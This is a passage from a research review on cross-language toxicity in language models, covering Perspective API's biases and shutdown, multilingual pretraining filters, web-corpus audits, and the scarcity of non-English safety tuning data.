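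Jain and colleagues argue that a modest amount of translated text need not be a problem, because the scores of the originals and the translations correlated at 0.725. But a constant shift does not affect a correlation. If every Czech translation scored exactly 0.1 higher than its original, the correlation would be perfect. A correlation of 0.725 also means that the original scores account for only about half of the variation in the translated ones.

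Translated prompts do not explain which languages scored highest and lowest, however. Czech and Hindi both scored high, and Dutch and Russian both scored low, but only the Czech and Dutch prompts include translations.

Recalculating the results without the translated prompts would be a simple way to settle the matter. This requires only the existing scores and a record of which prompts are translations.

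### The closure of Perspective API

Researchers will soon be unable to run further checks on the classifier. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and the company will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw says demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training text. In another 50, social scientists used it to measure online discussion. Most of the rest compared it with other classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers often made claims the tool could not support. They also conclude that researchers could measure the tool's biases but not explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the comments or what instructions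 the labellers received.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When another team rescored the prompts of *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed. Comparing an old score with a new one can therefore show a large improvement even if the models have not improved.

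Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare these scores with human labels after the API closes. But they will not be able to score the output of new models with it, so new results will not be directly comparable with those of Jain and colleagues or the Aya team. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models for each language, which would solve most of this problem.

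### Possible replacements

No existing alternative is ready to replace Perspective API for comparisons between languages. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most popular open classifier, covers seven languages and was trained on data Jigsaw published, so it may share some of Perspective API's faults. OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective API did. Llama Guard and similar models let users define unsafe text themselves, so teams with different definitions will get different results.

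OmniTOX, an open classifier from Meta described in *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), covers by far the most languages. An existing model first turns a sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar numbers in any language. A small network then uses these numbers to predict whether the sentence is toxic. The existing model supports 1,600 languages, and the team trained the network on about 60,000 labelled sentences in 30 of them. A version trained only on the English and Spanish sentences did almost as well, with an average AUC of 0.82 across the 30 languages, compared with 0.86 for the full version.

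OmniTOX could provide scores for many languages that Perspective API never covered. But its AUC ranged from 0.664 to 0.972 across the languages tested, and the team had no labelled data to test the other 1,570 or so. AUC also measures only how well a classifier ranks texts within a language. A classifier could have an excellent AUC in both German and Dutch and still score German texts higher than equally toxic Dutch ones, which would distort a comparison between the two languages. OmniTOX scores one sentence at a time, so it can also miss an insult that depends on the sentence before.

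A language model can also act as the judge. In the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, government institutes from several countries compared such a judge with human annotators in ten languages. They gave two open models mostly harmful requests, and both the judge and the annotators decided whether each reply was acceptable.

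The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). It was lower in Swahili than in French or Japanese, so disagreement did not simply follow the amount of data in each language. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

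The differences in safety between languages were about as large as these errors. By the annotators' count, every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of English. An error rate of 18.9% in Japanese could create or hide a gap of that size if most of the errors went in one direction. The exercise tested harmful advice rather than rude language, which may be easier to recognise. Most languages also had few annotators. Still, anyone who uses a model judge for toxicity should first check it against people in each language.

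### Which findings survive

Suppose that a classifier adds a fixed error $b_L$ to every score in language $L$. If $T_{m,L}$ is the true average toxicity of model $m$ in that language, the measured value is

$$\hat{T}_{m,L} = T_{m,L} + b_L$$

A comparison of one model in languages A and B then includes the difference between the two errors:

$$\hat{T}_{m,A} - \hat{T}_{m,B} = (T_{m,A} - T_{m,B}) + (b_A - b_B)$$

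But if we compare a model before and after a change, in the same language, the error cancels out:

$$\hat{T}_{2,A} - \hat{T}_{1,A} = T_{2,A} - T_{1,A}$$

Comparisons within one language are therefore much safer than comparisons across languages, though not perfectly safe. If the error grows with the score, as it may in German, the measured change will have the right direction but the wrong size. Researchers also have to score both sets of outputs with the same version of the classifier, and changes in the length or style of the replies can affect the scores.

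By this standard, the finding that refusal training barely changed Aya's unprompted toxicity holds up well, because the same classifier scored both versions in the same 14 languages. So does the finding that tuning reversed the toxicity ranking between Italian and a group of four other languages in Llama 2 and Mistral. A fixed classifier error could make Italian look better or worse, but it would do so both before and after tuning, so it could not explain the reversal.

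The high scores for German and Portuguese are not reliable evidence about models, and the low scores for Russian and Dutch are also doubtful. The little evidence available does not suggest that Indonesian's higher average toxicity comes from the classifier being too harsh on that language, since GPT-4's Indonesian replies scored about the same or higher after translation into English. But the gap of 0.02 is small enough that a modest error in any of the languages involved could produce it.

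## Are pretraining filters English-only, and does it matter?

Some pretraining filters cover languages other than English, and Google's researchers were filtering pages in other languages by 2020. But coverage is very uneven, and many developers do not say what they filter. Experiments in English show that removing toxic text makes a base model less toxic, although the effect can reverse after preference tuning. The limited multilingual evidence does not show that models write more toxic text in languages where more toxic pages remain in the training data.

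### How a filter removes a page

A blocklist, the simpler kind of filter, deletes any page that contains a listed word. It ignores context, so if "sex" is on the list, it deletes medical advice containing the word along with pornography. It also keeps hateful pages that contain no listed word.

Google's researchers used this method for C4, a corpus of English web text taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages were therefore more than three times as long as the others on average, perhaps because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

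When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The blocklist was uneven even within English, removing 42% of the documents that a language model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

A toxicity classifier scores each page, and the developers choose how much to remove, for example by setting a fixed cut-off. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, applied Perspective API to a version of C4 without the blocklist. Removing everything that scored above 0.95 left 98% of the data, and a cut-off of 0.3 left 61%.

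The other option is to remove a fixed share of pages in each language, starting with the highest scores. This avoids one problem with Perspective API, because adding 0.1 to every German score does not change the order of German pages. But it does not leave languages equally clean. Suppose 8% of pages are toxic in one language and 2% in another, and the classifier ranks them perfectly. If developers remove the top 5% in both, about 3% of the remaining pages will be toxic in the first language and none in the second.

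### Which languages the filters cover

Google extended C4 to 101 languages in mC4, the corpus used to train the multilingual model mT5. In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) had to replace some of C4's English rules. For example, C4 dropped lines that did not end in English punctuation. That rule would not work for many languages, so mC4 instead required at least three long lines per page. They still removed pages containing bad words, using lists from the same public collection as C4.

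That collection is Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the stock-photo company made to keep embarrassing suggestions out of its search box. Excluding Klingon and a second French list for Canada, its 28 lists cover 26 languages, or at most about a quarter of those in mC4. It has no list for Indonesian, Vietnamese, Bengali or Swahili. The lists may also be thinner outside English, since Shutterstock asks for additions "particularly in non-English languages". Xue and colleagues do not say which version they used, so mC4's filter may have covered fewer languages.

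A toxic page that escapes the filter can matter more in a small language. Xue and colleagues trained mT5 on small languages more often than their share of the corpus would suggest, by choosing each language *L* with a probability that depends on its number of pages |*L*|:

$$p(L) \propto |L|^{0.3}$$

By this formula, a language with a hundredth as many pages as another is chosen about a quarter as often, so each of its pages is about 25 times as likely to be chosen. This helps the model learn the smaller language, but it also repeats any toxic pages that remain.

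Apertus, the open Swiss model, is more recent and covers many more languages. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training it on text in 1,811 languages and filtering for toxicity in nine: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese.

For each of the nine, they trained a small classifier on labelled examples, half of them toxic. Like OmniTOX, it used an existing multilingual model's numerical representation of the text. They then removed the highest-scoring 5% of pages in each language. They also filtered 20 languages for quality, keeping pages that looked well structured and informative. The nearly 1,800 remaining languages had neither filter.

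The labels mostly concerned bias (by race, gender, religion or disability) and violence or abuse, so a classifier trained on them may miss ordinary swearing, which Perspective API would score as toxic. The team also exempted two English collections of educational pages, reasoning that selecting for education had already filtered them. One of these collections supplied the general English web text in the first stage of training. As a result, most English web text at that stage had not passed through the toxicity filter, while Dutch web text had, although the English text was probably clean for other reasons.

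In Apertus 1.5, the developers reused the same toxicity filters but extended the quality filter from 20 languages to 100 (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). For these languages, they kept only the 10% of pages that the classifier rated highest, and took a 10% sample of the text in the remaining languages. At least in this family of models, quality filtering is therefore spreading to more languages faster than toxicity filtering.

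A lack of word lists does not fully explain the narrow coverage. In 2022, researchers at Meta released Toxicity-200, a set of toxic-word lists for 200 languages. TextDetox, a 2024 competition on making toxic text polite, used some of those lists in its own for nine languages, including Amharic and Ukrainian, which Shutterstock's collection lacks. Developers could also use these lists to filter a pretraining corpus. But Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists because they remove harmless text, and a poorly checked list could do even more damage in a language with little text available.

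### What developers disclose

Many developers have reported no toxicity filter in any language. Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known models released up to early 2023, all of which had some kind of quality filter. Only four had a toxicity filter: T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM. BLOOM, the base of the BLOOMZ models, is the most multilingual of the 17, and its developers filtered out pornography. GPT-3 and PaLM, which were also trained on some non-English text, had only quality filters.

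Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets. They sorted the methods for filtering harmful text into eight types, from word lists to banned websites. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of such a filter. Newer reports tended to be vaguer than older ones. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content but does not describe them. These developers may filter text without reporting it, so outsiders cannot tell which languages they filter, if any.

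Filters differ enormously in strength. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven on samples of English web text and measured the share of sentences about named people that each one removed. Shutterstock's blocklist removed between 1.6% and 4.2%, depending on the gender and origin of the people mentioned. Perspective API removed 0.11% to 0.13%, and a filter that kept only text resembling popular web links removed 33% to 45%. A language with a blocklist and a language with a classifier could therefore both count as "filtered" but have very different training text.

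Pretraining filtering is better described as uneven and often undisclosed than as English-only. Widely spoken languages such as German and Spanish often get some filtering, while most of the world's languages get none.

### Does removing toxic text make output less toxic?

Pretraining filters affect toxicity in English base models. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, content or filtering of the training text. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and scored them for toxicity with Perspective API. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic continuations.

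The models trained on the most strictly filtered text were the worst at recognising toxicity when trained to do so. With a cut-off of 0.3, the average score for question answering also fell by 2.7%, though part of this may come from having less text to learn from. Developers therefore have a reason not to filter too strictly in any language, especially one with little text.

Perspective API was used both to filter the pretraining text and to score the models' outputs, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever this classifier rates as toxic. Still, the comparison is within one language, so a constant error in the scores would cancel out.

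Quality filtering improved the models at most tasks but made them write more toxic text. One reason may be that the filter favoured text resembling books, and books contained more profanity and sexual content than any other source. However, removing the highest-quality text also raised toxicity, and Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score cannot explain this.

If the same thing happens in other languages, a language with a quality filter but no toxicity filter could end up with more toxic output than one with neither. Apertus 1.5 had wider quality filtering than Apertus 1.0 and higher toxicity scores on the multilingual test. But its developers also changed much else, including the later tuning, so the higher scores are only a reason to investigate whether the filtering contributed.

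The mix of sources also matters. In other experiments, Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time from The Pile. With all sources included, 45.4% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. The figure fell to 43.5% without books and 42.1% without a collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users. It rose to 49.4% without Wikipedia, which was only about 2% of the data. Leaving out other sources, such as legal texts, changed the figure by up to two points, so some of these changes may be noise. But the rise without Wikipedia is about as large as many of the gaps between language groups in PolygloToxicityPrompts. Languages differ greatly in how much encyclopedic text they have, which could affect toxicity even if developers filtered every language the same way.

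### How toxic text can help later tuning

The case for filtering is weaker for models that developers have tuned after pretraining, which are the models most people use. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small English models on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice and scored its responses to 3,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

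They then compared several ways to reduce toxicity. They gave the model a written instruction to be respectful, fine-tuned it on examples of good answers, and trained it with DPO, a common method of preference tuning. They also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes.

| Method | Trained on C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
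|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Written instruction | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The base model trained with 4chan text was much more toxic, but every method left it less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. The difference was largest with DPO, which lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score by 33 points and the C4 model's by less than 2. DPO also only slightly reduced the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text, whereas strong steering reduced it noticeably.

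Li and colleagues think that a model needs to see toxic text to form a distinct internal concept of toxicity. A model represents many concepts as directions in a space with too few dimensions to keep them all separate. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other direction:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement value near 1 means that changing one concept will also change another. In a toy model, rare patterns became less entangled as they became more common in the training data. Simple classifiers applied to the language models' internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point better, on average, when the training data included 25% 4chan text. This fits the explanation, although such a small improvement may not account for the large difference after DPO.

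The results come from small models, one language and an extreme source of toxicity. The benefit was also smaller with 20% 4chan text than with 10%. The score after DPO rose to 16.0, still well below the score for C4 alone.

The experiment suggests that weak filtering may cause a lasting language gap mainly where later tuning is also weak. A language with unfiltered text but good preference tuning might end up with less toxic output than one with clean text. If the tuning works poorly, the base model's extra toxicity could remain.

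Adding 10% 4chan text to the training data raised the base model's toxicity score by about 0.15 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. If the effect were proportional, each extra percentage point of such text would add 0.015, so a difference of little more than one percentage point could produce GPT-3.5's gap between Indonesian and the high-resource group. The true figure could be quite different, because the first few toxic pages may matter more than later ones and most toxic web pages are probably milder than 4chan. But uneven filtering is at least a plausible cause of a gap this small.

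### Comparing four languages in mC4

If leftover toxic pages explain the language gap, a model trained on mC4 should write more toxic text in the languages where more of these pages remain. PolygloToxicityPrompts allows a rough check. Jain and colleagues found that fewer than 0.01% of the sampled pages were toxic in nine languages, including Czech and Dutch. Rates were higher in the other languages they took from mC4, including Hindi and Russian. Shutterstock's collection has a list for each of these four languages.

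| Language | Toxic pages left in mC4 | Toxicity of model output | Some prompts translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | Under 0.01% | Among the highest | Yes |
| Dutch | Under 0.01% | Among the lowest | Yes |
| Hindi | Higher | Among the highest | No |
| Russian | Higher | Among the lowest | No |

Czech and Dutch are the most useful pair to compare. Both had very few toxic pages left and some machine-translated prompts, yet the models' output was much more toxic in Czech. By the rough estimate above, even 0.01% of toxic text would raise average toxicity by only 0.00015, so the remaining pages are unlikely to explain the difference. Czech and Russian fit the filter explanation even less well, because the language with more toxic pages had less toxic output. But the Russian prompts included no translations, so that pair is less closely matched.

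Indonesian had no blocklist in Shutterstock's collection, yet Perspective API rated fewer than 0.01% of its mC4 pages as toxic. If mC4's filter checked every page against all the lists, it could have removed many Indonesian pages for containing English swear words. Alternatively, the pages may have been clean to begin with, or Perspective API may have missed the toxicity. If mC4 did contain so few toxic Indonesian pages, the missing blocklist can't explain the models' high toxicity in Indonesian.

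This evidence weakens the filter explanation but does not refute it. Aya 101 was the only multilingual model in Jain and colleagues' comparison that was built on mC4, through mT5. GPT-3.5 and BLOOMZ were trained on other datasets, and the filters for those may have left the Czech text much more toxic than the Dutch. Aya's later tuning could also have differed between the two languages.

The results are also uncertain because Perspective API may overestimate toxicity in Czech and underestimate it in Dutch. But this would not make the filter explanation more plausible, because the API should make the same errors on web pages, so Czech pages would be even less toxic than they appear.

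### What would test the explanation directly

The experiments by Longpre and colleagues and by Li and colleagues changed the toxicity of English training text and measured English output. To test the filter explanation, researchers would need to train a single model on text filtered in one language but not in another.

Researchers could train a small model on each of four versions of a Czech and Dutch dataset: neither language filtered, only Czech filtered, only Dutch filtered, and both filtered. Where a language is left unfiltered, they should remove the same amount of its text at random, so that the versions differ in toxicity but not in size. They could then compare the toxicity of each language's output across the versions. The version with only Czech filtered would also show whether toxic Dutch text makes Czech output more toxic. Repeating the measurements after preference tuning would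 show whether any difference lasts.

This need not take much compute. Each of Li and colleagues' models took at most 12 hours to train on 16 high-end chips. At that rate, training all four versions twice would take about 1,500 chip-hours, although a model that learns two languages may need more.

Apertus allows an easier but less conclusive test. Its toxicity filter covered nine of the 17 languages in PolygloToxicityPrompts, leaving out Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Swedish. The base models are public, so researchers could measure whether they write more toxic text in these eight languages. They could also compare related languages of which only the first was filtered, such as Polish with Czech or Dutch with Swedish. The nine filtered languages also tend to have more text, so a gap would not prove that the filter caused it. If there were no gap, it would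 be hard to argue that this filter makes much difference.

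## Is web text in smaller languages more toxic, or only noisier?

Web text in smaller languages is noisier on average, but audits give no clear sign that it is more toxic. In OSCAR, a web corpus with almost no filtering, auditors found pornography mainly in the largest languages. However, these audits are too small to rule out a modest difference, and they found too few insults and slurs to compare languages.

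"Low quality" often covers both toxic and noisy text. If a page labelled as Shona is really in Kinyarwanda, or is just a list of product codes, it is poor training text, but a model won't learn to insult people from it. Only toxic text would directly explain toxic output, though noise could contribute indirectly by leaving the model worse at the language.

### How much of the text is usable

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest check by human readers. Its 51 volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages, read samples from 205 datasets, each covering one language in one of five large collections. For each dataset, one person read about 100 lines, or all of them if there were fewer. The volunteers marked each line as usable, in the wrong language, or not language at all, and separately flagged offensive and pornographic content. In the three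 collections of translated sentence pairs, they also marked wrong translations.

| Collection | Usable | Wrong language | Not language | Pornographic | Pornographic, weighted by language size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 72.4% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 0.36% | 0.08% |
| OSCAR | 87.2% | 6.3% | 6.5% | 0.48% | 1.63% |
| ParaCrawl (pairs) | 76.1% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0.63% | 0.33% |
| CCAligned (pairs) | 29.3% | 9.4% | 31.4% | 5.30% | 2.86% |
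| WikiMatrix (pairs) | 23.7% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Smaller languages clearly had more noise. In mC4, languages with larger datasets tended to have a higher share of usable sentences (a rank correlation of 0.66). In the Shona sample, 58% of lines were in the wrong language, and in the Luxembourgish sample, 75% were not language. Across the five collections, fewer than half of the sentences were usable in 87 of the 205 samples, and 15 samples had no usable sentences.

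These problems are easy to overlook because large languages dominate the totals. Weighted by size, mC4 was 93% usable.

### Where the pornography was

OSCAR is the best guide to raw web text, because its makers sorted the text by language and removed duplicates but did no other filtering. The audit covered six languages with more than 100 million sentences each, and all six samples contained pornography, from 1% in English and Chinese to 5% in French. Among the 45 smaller languages, only Telugu had any. In total, 16 of about 600 sentences were pornographic in the large languages, compared with one of about 2,900 in the rest. If web text in smaller languages were more toxic to begin with, we would expect a higher rate in their samples.

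In mC4, the volunteers flagged only 19 of 5,314 sentences as pornographic. The highest share was 2.5%, in Hindi, followed by about 2% in Hausa, Sundanese, Swedish and Javanese. Most samples had none. The smaller languages had slightly more pornography than the large ones, so the average falls when weighted by size.

The pattern may differ from OSCAR's because of filtering, since the word lists behind mC4's filter did not cover Hausa, Sundanese or Javanese. If so, the difference would be evidence of uneven filters, not dirtier raw text. But 19 sentences are too few to support a confident conclusion.

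CCAligned had far more pornography, which made up 24% of the Oromo sample, 18% of the Wolof, and 14% of both the Nepali and the Latvian. Kreutzer and colleagues report more than 10% in 11 languages, although their detailed results show only nine. CCAligned's makers matched pages whose web addresses differed only in a language code, which may have favoured commercial sites that are automatically translated into dozens of languages.

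Much of this material could not have taught a model obscenities in the language concerned. In the Wolof sample, 95% of the lines were not language and none were usable, so most of the pornographic lines cannot have been Wolof sentences. The Latvian and Afrikaans samples were about 60% usable, so more of their pornography may have been readable. A small-language dataset can contain a lot of pornography, as CCAligned does, but developers use sentence pairs like CCAligned's mainly to train translation systems.

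Pornography is also only a partial proxy for toxicity. The volunteers flagged about three of the mC4 sentences (0.06%) and about five of the OSCAR sentences (0.14%) as offensive.

### What later audits found

In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had native or fluent speakers inspect documents in 23 languages from a newer web corpus, averaging 348 documents per language. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for some of these languages. Artifacts include leftover menus and cut-off text.

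| Language | Pornographic | Wrong language | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Bokmål | 2–7% | 0–3% | 12–20% |
| Finnish | 2–4% | 0% | 15–20% |
| English | 0–2% | 0–1% | 29–43% |
| Czech | 0–1% | 0–1% | 4–7% |
| Hindi | 0–1% | 0–4% | 20–33% |
| Russian | 0–1% | 0–1% | 4–9% |
| Yoruba | 0–3% | 4–11% | 7–16% |
| Asturian | 0–1% | 19–31% | 2–9% |
| Bosnian | 0% | 66–75% | 52–62% |

The noisier datasets here don't contain more pornography. The Bosnian dataset is mostly Serbian, yet the speakers found no pornography in it. Of the 23 languages, only Norwegian and Finnish have an interval that excludes zero, and both have plenty of web text.

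The models tested by Jain and colleagues wrote highly toxic text in Hindi and Czech but much less of it in Russian, although all three languages have the same low range for pornography. Those models were trained on other corpora, so the comparison is only rough, but it does not support the idea that dirtier web text causes the difference.

The previous version of the corpus gave similar results. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, found around 0–3% pornography in most of the 22 languages they inspected. The highest figure was 6%, in Turkish. They had already used a list of adult websites to remove pages, so these figures do not describe the raw web.

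*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) compares the amounts of junk and adult content in 26.5 million Slovak documents. An AI agent searched the documents for defects, and a native speaker checked samples of what it found. The agent wrote three rules to detect adult spam, each of which matched between 0.20% and 0.39% of the documents. One group of machine-generated pages made up 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of all the words. That group was more than five times as large as the adult spam the rules found, even if no page matched more than one rule. But the speaker checked only pages the rules caught, so they may have missed other adult pages.

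### Bibles and Wikipedia

In the smallest languages, much of the available text is religious or encyclopedic. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, a corpus covering more than a thousand languages. In about 70% of its 1,868 language-script combinations, more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Oepen and colleagues found that biblical sites supplied more than half of the documents in up to 25 of their datasets, especially for African languages.

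Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) audited an even wider range of languages in *MADLAD-400*. Two of them looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages, most of which they did not speak. They noted large amounts of Bible text in 141 languages and material from Jehovah's Witnesses in 37, but reported pornography in only ten.

If training text alone determined toxicity, models should be less toxic in these languages than in English, because scripture contains violence but few of the insults and obscenities found on forums. Perspective API does not cover the smallest languages, so nobody has used it to test this prediction. The prediction does not apply to Indonesian, Hindi or Czech, which have much more varied web text.

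Machine translation could have a different effect, since a translated page may be as rude as the original. How much small-language text is machine-translated is less certain, and hard to judge without a native speaker. The agent in the Slovak audit also reported a group of pages as machine-translated, but the native speaker found only 7% of those sampled defective, about the same as in a random sample.

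### Pollution in Chinese

Chinese has a very large amount of web text, but also some of the worst documented pollution. Kudugunta and colleagues found so much pornography in their Chinese data that they wrote a special filter, which removed 17% of the documents and 56% of the file size. Some of the removed text may have been harmless, since the filter deleted any document containing a listed phrase.

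Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, found traces of similar material in OpenAI's models. A model's vocabulary contains character sequences that are common in the text used to build it, so an odd entry is a clue to what that text contained. In the vocabulary shared by GPT-4o and several later models, the team classed 46.6% of the Chinese entries longer than two characters as polluted. Gambling accounted for 27.7% of these long entries and adult content for 13.2%. The older vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no such entries. The team also estimated that 2–3% of mC4's Chinese content was polluted, including pornography, gambling and other spam.

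When given one of the polluted phrases, GPT-4o often failed to explain or even repeat it, and tended to produce others like it. This is a plausible example of a model reproducing dirty training text, although the output was spam rather than abuse. The language had abundant data, so a shortage of text cannot be the reason.

### Why toxicity is harder to measure

Jain and colleagues measured toxicity in mC4 with Perspective API, a classifier that can check far more text than people can. They found almost no toxic pages in nine languages and higher rates in the others they checked, but the higher rates were not concentrated in languages with less data. Excluding English, four of the six high-resource languages had higher rates (German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese), compared with three of the nine medium-resource languages (Hindi, Portuguese and Russian). Indonesian, the only low-resource language,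 was among the nine with almost no toxic pages.

This is the most direct comparison of toxic web text by language, but it has two serious limits. The mC4 word filter had already removed many pages, and Perspective API overstates toxicity in German and probably in Portuguese. Without German and Portuguese, the higher-rate group would still include three of five high-resource languages and two of eight medium-resource ones.

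Even in English, the choice of tool can greatly change the result. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports toxicity in C4 at 0.01% with a word list and 5.75% with a classifier. C4's makers had already filtered it with a blocklist, so a low count from another word list is unsurprising.

Word lists are even less reliable across languages. When Kudugunta and colleagues applied Meta's toxic-word lists to translated sentence pairs, the filter flagged more than 3% of the documents in 40 languages. The Chinese and Korean documents did contain a lot of pornography. In most of the other languages, the filter caught harmless words that looked the same as toxic ones. Several languages had text from the Qur'an, and the lists included words such as "mercy" and "purity". Counting matches without checking them could therefore make a language whose text is mostly scripture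 look unusually toxic.

Human audits avoid these errors but need larger samples. If a reader finds no toxic text in 100 random sentences, the true rate could still be about 3%. The 4chan experiments suggest that a difference of even one percentage point could matter. To reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%, speakers would have to read about 2,300 pages per language. They would also need to use unfiltered pages and count insults and slurs separately from pornography.

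### How noise could matter indirectly

Poor data can make a model worse at a language. Pages whose language was wrongly identified teach it words and grammar from another language, and junk takes up training time. Removing the noise can also leave very little text. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues got the best results by discarding almost 65% of the pages that their software had labelled as Swahili.

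Kreutzer and colleagues found some support for this link in machine translation. Across 21 languages, translation quality correlated at 0.44 with the share of usable training sentences, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the estimated number of usable sentences. But languages with better data may also be easier to translate for other reasons.

Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of quality more directly in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*. They first trained small models on mC4 text. A model trained on English and French answered 53.5% of a set of English common-sense questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for an English-only model.

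They then translated high- and low-quality English text into French to vary quality and language separately. With high-quality text in both languages, the bilingual model came within one percentage point of the English-only model. When one language had high-quality text and the other low-quality text, English performance fell by about two points on average. Unequal data quality therefore explained much of the gap, although after shorter training a gap of 2 to 2.5 points remained even with high-quality text in both languages.

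The team also trained a filter on examples of good English text and used it to select French, German and Chinese pages. This improved performance by 2–4% and cut the gap between bilingual and single-language models to 1%.

The experiments measured reasoning and knowledge, not toxicity, and all the languages involved have plenty of text. "Quality" meant fluent, informative writing, which can still be offensive. The English experiments by Longpre and colleagues suggest that cleaning up noisy text in smaller languages could make models more capable without making them less toxic.

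## Does the scarcity of non-English preference and refusal data explain the gap?

The scarcity of preference and refusal data outside English can explain part of the gap. In one small Llama model, a language gap appears only after safety tuning. But tuning a model on English alone makes it much less toxic in other languages, and a lack of tuning data cannot explain why base models write toxic text. Scarcity can at most explain the toxicity that remains after tuning in languages where English data works less well.

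### How scarce the data are

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, searched the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024 for papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. Of the relevant papers, 169 studied only English and 49 studied at least one other language. In 2024 alone, the figures were 118 and 35. Chinese came second to English, with about a tenth as many papers. The difference in number between English-only papers and the rest has widened every year since 2021, but mainly because the field has grown. English-only papers made up 76% of the total in 2023 and 77% in 2024.

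Papers are only a proxy for training data, and this search would miss a paper on toxicity whose abstract never mentions safety. But a count of datasets gives almost the same proportion. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* cites a 2025 review by Röttger and colleagues, in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78%) were only in English. Preference tuning has a similar bias. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* reports that most work on it has covered a few well-resourced languages such as English and Chinese.

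The best-known open collections also cover few languages. HarmBench, a common test of whether models refuse harmful requests, is in English, and so are the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, which developers use for training. A set of hand-checked harmful prompts from the Aya project covers eight languages. RefusEU, released with *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* in 2026, has more than 4,000 pairs of answers in each of 12 European languages. MSafeTemp, from October 2026, is by far the widest, with training prompts in 44 languages.

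*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives two reasons why non-English preference and refusal data are hard to produce: native speakers are expensive to recruit, and language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. The researchers instead replaced the harmful words in an English prompt with labelled blanks, had a model translate the now harmless template, and then filled in the blanks.

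Companies may hold much more data than they publish. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 highly ranked models that had technical reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and testing in several languages. Some of the other companies may have done this work without reporting it.

### Toxic wording and refusal need different data

There are two kinds of safety training data, and a shortage of one need not have the same effect as a shortage of the other. In data about toxic wording, the prompt is typically half a sentence, and the model learns to prefer a civil continuation to an insulting one. In refusal data, the prompt is a harmful request, and the model learns to prefer a refusal to a helpful answer.

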